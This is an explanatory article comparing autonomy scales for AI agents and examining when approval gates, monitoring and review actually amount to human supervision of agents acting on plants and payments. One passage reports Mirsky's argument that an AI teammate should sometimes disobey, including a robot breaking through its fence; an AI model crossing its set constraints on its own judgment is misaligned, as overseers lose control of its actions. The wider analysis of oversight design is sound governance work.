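# Graduated autonomy levels for AI systems, and the case against unsupervised write access to physical and financial systems

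## What are autonomy, write access and supervision in an AI system?

Graduated autonomy means setting defined levels for how much an AI system may do before a person must approve, watch or review its actions. At the lowest level, the system only supplies information. At higher levels, it proposes actions or carries them out once a person agrees, and at the highest it acts without anyone checking first. Engineers have long used such levels for self-driving cars, and organisations now write similar ones for AI in offices and factories.

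The steps matter most where a mistake moves money or machinery. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas a wrong command to a valve or a bank takes effect by itself. This is why people commonly advise against unsupervised write access, which is permission for an AI system to change a live plant or account when no person could stop or undo the change before it does harm. That advice cannot rest on an objection to automation itself, because conventional software has adjusted valves and sent orders to stock exchanges for decades without human approval of each action.

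### How text becomes an action

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces text. Writing "open the valve to 60 per cent" does not by itself move a valve. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to plan steps towards a goal and act through software tools.

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of an AI agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition is much narrower, requiring actions that serve a goal over an extended period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. In practice, most people mean something close to the features in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media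 Development Authority (IMDA). These are some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as one that searches a database or sends an email. The agent uses it through a tool call, which works roughly as follows.

1. A developer supplies the model with a list of tools, describing what each one does and what inputs it needs.
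2. The model produces a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the inputs, for example an account number and an amount.
3. The software around the model, often called scaffolding, reads that text, checks it against the agent's permissions and runs the function.
4. The function contacts the database, bank or machine, and the scaffolding passes the result back to the model as new text, from which the model works out its next step.

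So the model never deals with the bank directly. Its text turns into an action at step 3, where an organisation can refuse the call, cap the amount or hold everything until a person consents. A round can also start without a person. In guidance written with five partner agencies, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) describes how designers give agents "triggers", conditions that start their work. The arrival of an invoice could be one.

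Tools that let AI agents change things have quickly become common. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent. The number of published servers (small programs that each bundle a few tools) able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads count installations rather than calls, and Stein cautions that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. Two thirds of the tools serve software development. Industrial tools are in a small residual category with health care, logistics and several other fields, though public listings would not include a plant's private integrations.

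### What an agent can touch

An agent's action-space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow, regardless of who decides to take them. IMDA describes it by which systems the tools can reach and what the agent may do there. The tools may reach only a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where nothing the agent does affects live systems; the organisation's internal systems, such as its databases; or external systems that belong to someone else. Read access lets the agent only view information, while write access lets it change something outside itself, such as a record, a payment or a valve setting.

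Write access comes in degrees. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the US standards institute's 2025 summary of a workshop with about 140 experts, puts "constrained write" between read-only and full write access. An agent that can fill in one form in one application has constrained write access, while one that can operate a whole computer has nearly full write access. NIST also distinguishes trusted environments from untrusted ones, such as the open internet, because what an agent reads can affect what it does.

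An agent's action-space can be larger than the names of its tools suggest. In Stein's example, a user can give ChatGPT access to their Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a tool that runs code with the right access token. Similarly, an agent with no payment tool can still pay people if it controls a browser that is logged in to a bank account. Agents that operate a screen, mouse and keyboard can in principle do whatever a person could do at that computer.

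Instructing an agent not to use a tool does not shrink its action-space either, because the agent can still call the tool. IMDA therefore recommends blocking the call with access controls rather than discouraging it in the prompt.

### How freely it decides

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal. IMDA says it depends mainly on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent told to use its own judgment has far more to decide than one that must follow a detailed written procedure. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action; a person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time; a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount; or a person only observes, perhaps auditing the record later. Other bodies set different boundaries and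 count different things as levels.

Some of the literature uses "autonomy" for what a system is technically able to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as a capacity to act without external direction or control. An organisation can authorise much less than a system is capable of, and the level it authorises is the permitted autonomy. Changing that level can be as simple as editing a settings file. Stein notes that users can configure the same coding agent to ask before it acts or to run through many steps from one prompt.

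People often run access and autonomy together, since the agents that worry them tend to have a lot of both. But each can be large while the other is small. IMDA illustrates this with an agent for software engineering:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees the list of files, but needs approval to open one. Cannot write or use the web. | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure. |
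| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file as it sees fit to diagnose a fault. Cannot write or reach external systems. | Browses, writes code, tests it and releases it to users, all independently. |

An organisation worried about the agent that releases code on its own therefore has two remedies. It can require human approval, which leaves the agent's access unchanged but makes safety depend on an attentive person. Or it can withdraw write access, so that the agent can still freely choose what to look at but can no longer release code.

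### The machinery of a plant

Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants run on operational technology (OT). NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* defines it as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

Much industrial control works in loops. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature. A controller, typically a rugged industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the reading with a target value, the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or a motor's speed to close the gap. The loop repeats, often many times a second. Operators watch the process, answer alarms and change setpoints on the screens of supervisory systems, which sit above the controllers. An operator therefore usually moves a valve indirectly, by changing the setpoint that the controller acts on.

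Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the main controller does. On a reactor, it might cut off the raw material when the temperature gets too high.

Engineers commonly describe how these parts fit together with the Purdue model, a layered map of a plant's devices and networks. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, use it in their joint guidance on AI in OT:

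- Level 0 holds the field devices, meaning sensors and the actuators that move things.
- Level 1 holds the local controllers, such as PLCs.
- Level 2 holds supervisory systems for a single process or production line, including the operators' screens.
- Level 3 holds systems for the whole site, among them the historian, a database of past readings.
- Levels 4 and 5 are the enterprise and business networks, which is to say ordinary office computing.

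AI is already used across this map, but the type varies by level. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, trained for instance to spot a failing pump, and some modern PLCs run small ones. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. To move a valve, an agent built on a language model would have to send its command down from the office network, across boundaries that engineers built largely to stop office traffic from reaching the machines.

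### A cooling agent and a payments agent

This section uses two invented agents as examples, both built on language models. The first, the cooling agent, works at a chemical plant, where water running through a jacket around a reactor carries away the heat of the reaction. The reactor overheats if it gets too little water, while too much slows the reaction and wastes water and pumping power. A programmable logic controller (PLC) holds the flow at its setpoint, and the agent looks for a better setpoint as conditions change.

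The payments agent works in a firm's accounts department. It compares each supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Its task is to get correct invoices paid on time.

| | Cooling agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | Receives temperatures and flows and reports trends. | Reads invoices and the ledger and flags duplicates. |
| **Recommending** | Suggests a new setpoint. An operator decides and enters it. | Drafts a list of payments. A clerk decides and enters them at the bank. |
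| **Acting with approval** | Sends a setpoint to the control system, which holds it until an operator accepts. | Submits a payment order, which the bank holds until a finance officer releases it. |
| **Acting alone** | Changes the setpoint, and the controller moves the valve at once. | Pays the supplier. Staff see the payment afterwards. |

An AI system can read a plant's data without a connection into the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC favour designs in which the plant sends data out, so that the AI system has no standing access to the control network.

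Recommending and acting with approval can look much the same to the person at the screen, who reads a proposal and says yes or no, but they differ greatly in access. A cooling agent that recommends cannot change the flow, so if the operator goes home, the flow stays where it is. A cooling agent that acts with approval already has write access, and its commands reach the valve only through an approval gate, a point at which the system must wait for a person's consent. If a technician misconfigures that gate, the agent acts alone, using the write access it already had.

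Recommending can still cause harm, since operators may come to follow whatever appears on the screen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this when they score an agent's causal power from 0 to 5. They give a 3 to an agent with constrained powers over physical equipment, and a 4 to one with comprehensive influence that works only through people. They offer the scores as heuristics. Their scheme sorts environments into simulated ones, ones the agent can affect only through people, and physical ones with tangible objects. This leaves out a payments agent acting alone, which moves real money without going through a person or moving a physical object.

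AI systems that act alone also vary widely in what they are allowed to do. The plant might let the cooling agent choose any flow between 40 and 60 cubic metres an hour, with the controller rejecting anything else. The firm might let the payments agent pay up to £500, and only to suppliers it has paid before. Limits like these, enforced outside the AI system, make up an operating envelope. A payments agent allowed to send any sum to any account also acts alone, but it poses a much greater financial risk.

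An action is supervised if a competent person can stop or undo it before it does harm. Suppose the cooling agent lowers the flow without asking, but the reactor warms slowly enough that an operator who is watching has ten minutes to restore it. That action is supervised. If the payments agent sends money that the firm can no longer recall by the time anyone reads the bank statement, the action is unsupervised, even if the log is complete. Supervision therefore depends largely on reversibility, meaning whether somebody can undo the effects, how fast, and with how much effort or expense. An approval gate does not guarantee supervision, since a clerk who releases two hundred payments in a minute has supervised very little. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias.

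Both agents could run with any mix of these permissions, and the technology exists to let either act alone. Which combinations of access and autonomy are defensible on live systems?

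## Which scales of autonomy exist, and what does each measure?

Organisations usually describe such combinations by giving each system a level on one of at least a dozen autonomy scales. Level 3 on one scale describes an agent that a person supervises throughout, while level 3 on another describes an agent that mostly works alone.

To compare the scales on one example, suppose the payments agent can pay known suppliers up to £500 at a time and reports each payment to staff afterwards. The bank holds any other payment until a finance officer approves it.

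### From undersea vehicles to cars

The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They set out ten levels. Most people now cite the shortened version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which runs roughly as follows:

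1. The person does everything, without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
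9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Up to level 4, the computer does progressively more of the choosing. If the person does nothing, the action never takes place at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer always acts, and the levels differ mostly in how much the person learns about the action. If nobody can reverse a payment, levels 7 and 9 differ mainly in how soon the firm finds out.

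Parasuraman and colleagues also replaced the single scale with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each runs from manual to fully automatic. An accounts department could fully automate reading and matching invoices, let software suggest which ones to pay, and have a clerk make the payments. That arrangement is level 4 on the ten-level scale, and so is a program that suggests payments from figures the clerk has typed in by hand, although the clerk's job is very different in the two cases.

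People outside the field are most likely to know the scale for cars. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, defines six levels in its standard J3016. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A level 1 car handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 car handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car is also limited to certain conditions, but can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

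Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain. It might consist of particular roads, speeds and weather. A level means little without its domain, since a level 4 shuttle confined to one campus can reach far fewer places than a level 2 car with an attentive driver.

Several people have adapted the driving levels for AI. Reavis (2026), chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposed one such scale for discussion in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. At level 0 the AI system only informs people. At level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 a person approves a whole plan, which the system then carries out. At level 3 the system acts alone within boundaries people set and asks about anything outside them. At level 4 it acts across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies. At level 5 it can set its own goals and perhaps modify its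 own behaviour.

A level 5 car in J3016, the original scale, drives itself everywhere, but the passenger still chooses where it goes. Reavis's level 5 concerns who chooses the destination, which J3016 does not rank.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, started from the same driving levels but treats limits differently from Reavis, who wants boundaries that the system is technically unable to cross. Her level 4 is full autonomy under constraints, with a person able to override the agent. She argues that a good artificial teammate should sometimes disobey, and imagines a level 4 warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. A firm that buys an agent with "autonomy under constraints" would need to know whether the agent can cross those constraints.

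### What the user does

Among scales for agents built on language models, other papers most often borrow the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each of five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on what the agent can do, it describes one agent at every level with the same model, tools, computer and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

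- **L1, operator.** The user plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it. The agent might suggest search terms or summarise a report when the user clicks a button.
- **L2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, and they divide up the tasks. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent does most of the planning and work, and asks the user about preferences or matters of expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
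- **L4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants consent for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need consent.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Each step up removes a particular kind of user influence. Between L2 and L3 the user loses the ability to take direct control, between L3 and L4 most of the say over the plan, and between L4 and L5 the veto over single actions. Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and L4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They also worry that an L4 user will lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes.

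Two features of this scale matter to anyone who wants to use it as a safeguard. First, the "user" need not be human. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI agent, so a payments agent whose approver is a second agent could count as L4 without any person seeing a payment. Second, their proposed method for assigning levels largely measures ability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent passes a chosen threshold. The help it needed determines its level. A highly competent agent would pass unaided and be rated L5, even if its developers had built it to ask before every action.

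Singapore's IMDA cites Feng and colleagues' scale as the source of its own four degrees of human involvement. Version 1.5, from May 2026, combines the collaborator and the consultant into one degree, in which a person can either take over the work or pause it and ask for changes. At the top of both scales is an observer, but IMDA's does not have to approve anything, whereas Feng and colleagues' has no way to. IMDA's version is easier for a company to apply because each degree is defined by which steps need approval. But it doesn't distinguish a user who can take control from one who can only ask for changes, which would matter in an emergency.

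### What an organisation permits

A scale based on the user's role still does not settle how much freedom a given agent should have. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by six ExxonMobil employees, proposes two scales to address this, one for what the organisation allows and one for what the system can do. It compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still get a signature.

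| | Permitted autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A1: does one bounded task when a person calls it | C1: recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called |
| **2** | A2: gives advice, and people carry out everything | C2: reasons well enough to help with decisions, such as forecasts |
| **3** | A3: does multi-step work under supervision | C3: reasons, plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person defines |
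| **4** | A4: pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step | C4: plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| **5** | A5: acts within policies that people authorised beforehand | C5: runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts |

At A3, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the organisation must be able to reverse them or otherwise limit the damage. At A4, actions may be irreversible, and safety depends on how well people chose the goal and the limits. At A5, people have handed over the authority to make decisions within a policy, and a failure points to a bad policy or unclear accountability. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

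The company's data platform, which collects readings from drilling sensors, has different levels on the two scales. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent sends one agent to look for gaps, a second to diagnose the cause and a third to start a repair job. Each works at C3 alone, but together they turn a goal into a plan and carry it out, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. The company permits only A3, because a bad repair job can corrupt downstream data. It also keeps a second system, which advises oil-field engineers, one level below its capability.

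These are the company's own accounts of its decisions. They show that a large firm can keep the two questions separate in practice, but they do not establish that two reviewers would choose the same level for the same agent. Zheng and colleagues list that among the things they still have to study.

Linking the scales is less convincing than separating them. Zheng and colleagues cap autonomy by capability, so a C1 system can have at most A1 and a C3 system at most A3. This makes sense for an agent doing open-ended work, since nobody should leave a job to a system that cannot do it. But banks already let fairly simple models approve or decline card payments within milliseconds. A pattern-recognition model of this kind is C1, so it would be limited to A1, where it acts only when a person calls it. Industrial controllers present the same problem because they do very little reasoning and act alone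 all day. Zheng and colleagues do write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which seems right, but their table of ceilings doesn't allow for this.

### Adding reach and containment

Permitted autonomy leaves out what an agent's tools can reach. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore gave action-space a scale of its own, which they call agency. They took the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues and added five levels of agency:

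- L1: the agent works only with text that someone supplies.
- L2: it uses safe local tools, such as code in a sandbox.
- L3: it can read external sources.
- L4: it can write things that people can cheaply undo, such as drafts and pending records.
- L5: it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions and payments.

The agency scale rates an action by how hard it is to reverse, so requiring approval does not change the action's level. A payment is agency L5 whether the agent sends it alone or a finance officer releases it, because the money is equally hard to recover. The approval requirement affects the level on the autonomy scale instead.

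Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy and agency as independent. Safin and Balta accept that designers can set the two independently, but argue that they shouldn't. In their view, people have less chance to correct a more autonomous agent, so it should be able to do fewer consequential things. They sketch this as a set of curves, each joining combinations of autonomy and agency that are equally workable. A person commanding a powerful tool step by step can be workable, and so can an agent that monitors new legislation unattended with read-only access. An agent that files contracts by itself from start to finish is the hardest to justify. Safin and Balta offer the curves as illustrations and don't claim a formula behind them.

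*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) uses four axes. It is meant to let a bank make a claim about an agent that someone else can test. The claim must state how autonomous the agent is, where it operates, what it may and may not do, and what contains it. The paper is a working draft from September 2026 and comes partly from MLCommons, an industry group known for AI benchmarks. Its first author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks.

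Their autonomy axis has five tiers, which they define partly by what happens when the agent cannot continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| **T0** | Reads or suggests only | Nobody needs to, since a person does the work |
| **T1** | Helps with single actions that a person starts | That person |
| **T2** | Does a multi-step task, with a person approving every material action | That person, continuously |
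| **T3** | Does the whole task, asking for help when unsure or when it meets a defined hazard | A person, after a handover |
| **T4** | Acts within its limits without approval, while software blocks anything outside them | The system itself, by going into a tested safe state where possible |

An agent with no defined limits or fallback is rated U, for unprofiled. The remaining axes borrow from engineering and security. The operating domain axis adapts a concept from driving and has 52 candidate uses in finance. The action axis has twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard their effects are to reverse, from reading (A1) through moving funds (A9) to creating further agents (A12). The control envelope lists the safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps, approval gates and isolation from live systems.

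Hsu and colleagues also assign tiers by observed behaviour, while most scales use design. An agent designed for T2 counts as T3 if the records show that reviewers approve everything immediately and never edit or reject anything. On the scales of Feng and colleagues and IMDA, simply having an approval step seems to be enough.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives each agent a single rating, for risk rather than autonomy. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and how many systems the agent reaches. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or operates at Feng and colleagues' L5. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low-risk if every score is 1. The average is redundant because it cannot reach 1.5 unless at least one score is above 1, so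 apart from the L5 rule, the highest score determines the rating. This prevents low scores on other dimensions from hiding a serious risk, but it also puts most agents that can do anything irreversible in the same category.

### One payments agent on every scale

The payments agent with the £500 limit comes out as follows. Some placements are judgement calls, because the scales were written for other purposes.

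| Scale | What rises with the level | The payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | How much the computer decides, then how little it has to tell the person | 7 for small payments, 5 for the rest |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four scales | How automatic each function is | High for gathering, analysing and choosing; mixed for carrying out |
| SAE J3016, 0–5 | How much the car drives, and in how many conditions | Made for cars; nearest to 3 or 4 |
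| Reavis, 0–5 | How broad a thing people consent to | 3 |
| Mirsky, L0–L5 | How far the agent decides without its human teammate | L3 |
| Feng and colleagues, L1–L5 | How little the user takes part | L4 |
| IMDA, four degrees | How few steps need approval | Third of four |
| Zheng and colleagues, A1–A5 | How much the organisation authorises | A3 if the firm can reverse or limit the harm from small payments, otherwise A4 |
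| Zheng and colleagues, C1–C5 | What the system is able to do | C3 |
| Safin and Balta, two scales of L1–L5 | How little people are involved; how consequential the actions are | Autonomy L4, or L5 for small payments; agency L5 |
| Hsu and colleagues, T0–T4 and three more axes | How much the agent handles before someone or something else takes over | T3, with action class A9 |
| Liu and colleagues, low to high | The worst score on any dimension | High if the firm cannot recover the money |

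The driving scale fits the agent badly because a car cannot safely stop making decisions in the middle of a road. A held payment usually does no harm for a day or two, so waiting for the finance officer is a safe state. The agent therefore resembles a level 4 car, even though it asks a person for help like a level 3 one.

The scales disagree most about where to place an agent that needs approval only for critical steps. Feng and colleagues and IMDA both place it one step from the top. Zheng and colleagues place it in the middle, at A3, and consider that a normal level for a company to use. If the firm's policy barred any agent above level 3 from making payments, it would exclude this agent on Feng and colleagues' scale and allow it on Reavis's. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, the result would depend on whether the firm can get £500 back, which is open to dispute.

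The two scales rank approval differently partly because they measure different things. Feng and colleagues rank how much the user takes part. A user who only approves does less than one who edits plans or answers questions, so approval sits near the top of their scale. Zheng and colleagues rank how much authority the organisation gives away, and they place two further levels above approval for agents that may take irreversible actions without asking. They also consider what happens to actions that nobody approves. Feng and colleagues require approval for consequential actions but acknowledge that it may be hard to determine which actions those are.

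That choice can matter more than the level. If the firm raised its limit from £500 to £50,000, a single wrong payment could cost a hundred times as much, but the agent would remain at L4 for Feng and colleagues, at level 3 for Reavis and in IMDA's third degree.

A smaller disagreement concerns the lowest levels. The scales from Reavis and from Hsu and colleagues both rank advice below action, so an agent that only recommends payments is rated zero on each. Zheng and colleagues reverse the order. Their A1 agent carries out one small task on command, while their A2 agent only advises. They seem to reason that a person can directly correct a single task they asked for, whereas bad advice can affect larger decisions. But if the task is to send a payment, A1 involves write access and A2 does not, so a lower level does not always mean less access.

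Different scales use the same label for different things. Zheng and colleagues use "A3" for supervised work over several steps, while Hsu and colleagues use it for drafting something for a person. An organisation that writes levels into a contract or policy should therefore name the scale and state what each level permits.

### Objections to levels

Some critics object to using levels at all, not just to inconsistent numbering. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy because, it argued, they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. A year later Bradshaw and three colleagues included levels among *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They pointed out that autonomy can mean being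 able to manage without help or being free from outside control, and that a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Zheng and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they separate capability from permission.

One objection is that a single number hides too much. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) defines one set of permissions, A, as contained in another, B, if B allows every request that A allows. Suppose A lets the payments agent send up to £500 to any supplier, and B lets it send up to £5,000 but only to suppliers the firm has paid before. Neither contains the other, because A allows £400 to a new supplier, which B forbids, and B allows £3,000 to an old supplier, which A forbids. The sets are therefore only partially ordered, and numbering them on a single scale would add a ranking that containment doesn't provide.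 A firm may still judge that one set is riskier, but it then has to weigh fraud by new suppliers against larger mistakes with old ones.

Some researchers who study how operators use automation also object on empirical grounds. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that existing models of types and levels may not describe how people behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions fail to match what happens in real settings. If so, moving a plant from one level to the next may not affect its operators as the scale predicts. This objection also applies to the four-function model, so adding more scales does not by itself answer it.

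Finally, a ladder suggests that higher is better, and the vocabulary reinforces this. Zheng and colleagues compare their capability levels to career steps from junior operator to senior operator to plant manager, and Reavis's title includes "leveling up". A single line from manual to automatic also wrongly implies that more automation always means less human control. If the firm replaces a clerk's hurried approvals with a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed, it automates more of the work and may control the outcome better.

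Most people who write autonomy scales for agents deny that a higher level is better. Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy does not necessarily make a better agent, and Safin and Balta say that low autonomy is often a deliberate choice. These statements are sincere but probably won't stop some readers from treating the levels as a ranking, since a manager who sees their own product rated 2 and a competitor's rated 4 may not read the accompanying text.

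Their better reply is that people need a scale simple enough to use. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels partly because lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to apply them. Reavis points to the driving levels, which gave regulators, manufacturers and insurers a common language. Hsu and colleagues' profile gives far more information about an agent, but filling one in means going through five tiers, twelve action classes, dozens of uses and 55 possible controls. For a company with thousands of agents, a single level is a reasonable way to decide which need a closer look.

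A single autonomy level is a poor way to decide what an agent may do, because it seems to hide important differences between agents. Recent schemes largely reflect this problem by using several axes. A useful description of a payments agent, for example, has to include its £500 limit, its list of known suppliers and whether the bank can recall the money, and the level adds very little to those details.

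### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and three colleagues took the strongest position on the top of the scale in a 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. As Safin and Balta summarise it, they argue that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy, and that semi-autonomous systems, which keep meaningful human oversight, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. The argument is appealing because removing people from a process leaves fewer who might notice a mistake, and the most autonomous systems have nobody to do so.

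Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can build up over many steps. But they make exceptions for tasks where the information is too complex for people to understand, so that their involvement can make the result worse, and for agents in closed environments, which cannot affect anything outside. They also think earlier frameworks, including that of Mitchell and colleagues, tend to treat high autonomy as the natural level for a capable agent. They object to this because a very capable agent can also work well at L1.

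Hsu and colleagues think that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human fallback, which would mean that risk does not always rise with autonomy. At T3, safety depends on a person taking over when asked, but people who supervise a competent system for months tend to become slow and inattentive. At T4, safety depends on limits in software and a tested safe state.

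Mitchell and colleagues could answer that this comparison changes two things at once, because the T4 system has better engineering as well as less supervision. If the T3 system had the same limits and the same safe state, adding a human supervisor would be unlikely to make it less safe. That is plausible as long as the supervisor does not introduce errors and the designers do not build weaker limits because they expect someone to be watching. Whether either happens depends on the particular workplace, so it cannot be settled by a general rule about autonomy.

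The scales also differ in what they count as fully autonomous, which affects what a ban would cover. Reavis's level 5 agent can choose its own goals, and he says no company should deploy one today. Zheng and colleagues would permit their A5 agent, which stays within policies that people wrote, in selected cases with strong safeguards. Hsu and colleagues' T4 includes the software that already screens card payments. A ban on everything that acts without approval would shut down fraud screening, while a ban on systems that choose their own goals would not affect ordinary banking.

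Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is also about what people should build. An organisation deciding how much autonomy to permit has a narrower choice. Reavis asks whether any AI system should have level 4 autonomy over financial transactions or physical systems, and leaves each organisation to decide based on how much risk it will tolerate.

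## What separates supervised from unsupervised action?

Whether an AI system can safely act alone on bank accounts or machinery depends largely on what people could still do if it made a mistake. Organisations use "human supervision" to describe very different arrangements, from a person approving every action before it takes effect to someone reading a log at the end of the week.

### Five forms of supervision

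The scales use various names for the forms below, which run from the strongest to the weakest.

| Form | What the person does | Effect on a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval of each action** | Consents before anything takes effect | Prevents it, if the person sees what is wrong |
| **Approval of a plan** | Consents to a set of steps, which the agent then carries out | Prevents harm that is visible in the plan |
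| **Approval of critical steps** | Consents only to certain actions, such as payments above £500 | Prevents harm from those actions only |
| **Live monitoring with a veto** | Watches, and can halt or reverse an action | Prevents harm if the person is fast enough |
| **Review afterwards** | Reads the records later | Usually only reveals it, though this may prevent a repeat |

Approving a plan gives a person less control than it appears to, because a plan is only a prediction of what the agent will do. If the payments agent proposes to "pay the invoices that match their orders", the finance officer consents before the agent has matched any invoices. Agents also change their plans when they meet obstacles. Some agents display a plan without asking for approval, as Feng and colleagues describe at their approver level.

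A plan binds an agent only if software checks each action against it. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum it may transfer. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those terms. The company says this stops the agent from exceeding its authority, but wrong salaries within the limit could presumably still be paid.

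If only critical steps need approval, somebody has to decide which steps are critical. IMDA suggests actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, or unusual, such as a delivery route twice the median length. A fixed threshold is easy to enforce but also easy to evade. A supplier can avoid the finance officer's review by splitting a £5,000 bill into ten invoices of £500, unless the software also limits the daily total.

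IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the people who approve it are unreachable. That is sensible for payments, but a plant may need a different default. If the agent controlling cooling asks for more water because the reactor is heating up, leaving the request unanswered is dangerous. The off-switch that Feng and colleagues give their observer lets it veto later payments but not reverse those already made.

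Reviewing an action afterwards can occasionally count as supervision. Suppose an agent updates salary records on the 20th, a manager checks them on the 25th, and the firm pays its staff on the 28th. The manager can still correct a mistake before anyone receives the wrong amount.

### The timing test

A person watching a live system can prevent harm only if:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to intervene < time to harm**

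Suppose the agent controlling the cooling wrongly cuts the water flow during the most vigorous part of the reaction, and the reactor reaches its temperature limit 90 seconds later. An alarm sounds after 20 seconds. The operator takes 60 seconds to confirm that the problem is the flow and not a faulty sensor. The valve takes another 30 seconds to reopen, so the water returns after 110 seconds, 20 seconds after the reactor passes its limit. The action was unsupervised even though the operator made no mistake. The plant's safety instrumented system should still shut the reaction down, but it would do so even if nobody were in the control room.

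If the same reactor were warming slowly, the operator could easily restore the flow in time. Whether an action is supervised therefore depends on the conditions in which it is taken, so an organisation cannot establish supervision once for the whole agent.

The plant could change any of the four times. If an alert sounded as soon as the agent sent its command, the total would fall to 90 seconds, which is still too long. If operators were allowed to press a button that restores the previous setpoint before finding the cause, the decision might take only 15 seconds, which would cut the original total to 65 seconds. The controller could also reject large changes, so that a wrong setting would take five minutes to overheat the reactor. Engineers would also want a safety margin, since the temperature may keep rising after the water returns.

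Average response times can mislead. If operators usually respond in 65 seconds but need more than 90 on one occasion in ten, they will respond too late to about one wrong setting in ten. An operator who watches several reactors may also be dealing with another alarm, and a 30-second delay would turn a 65-second response into a 95-second one.

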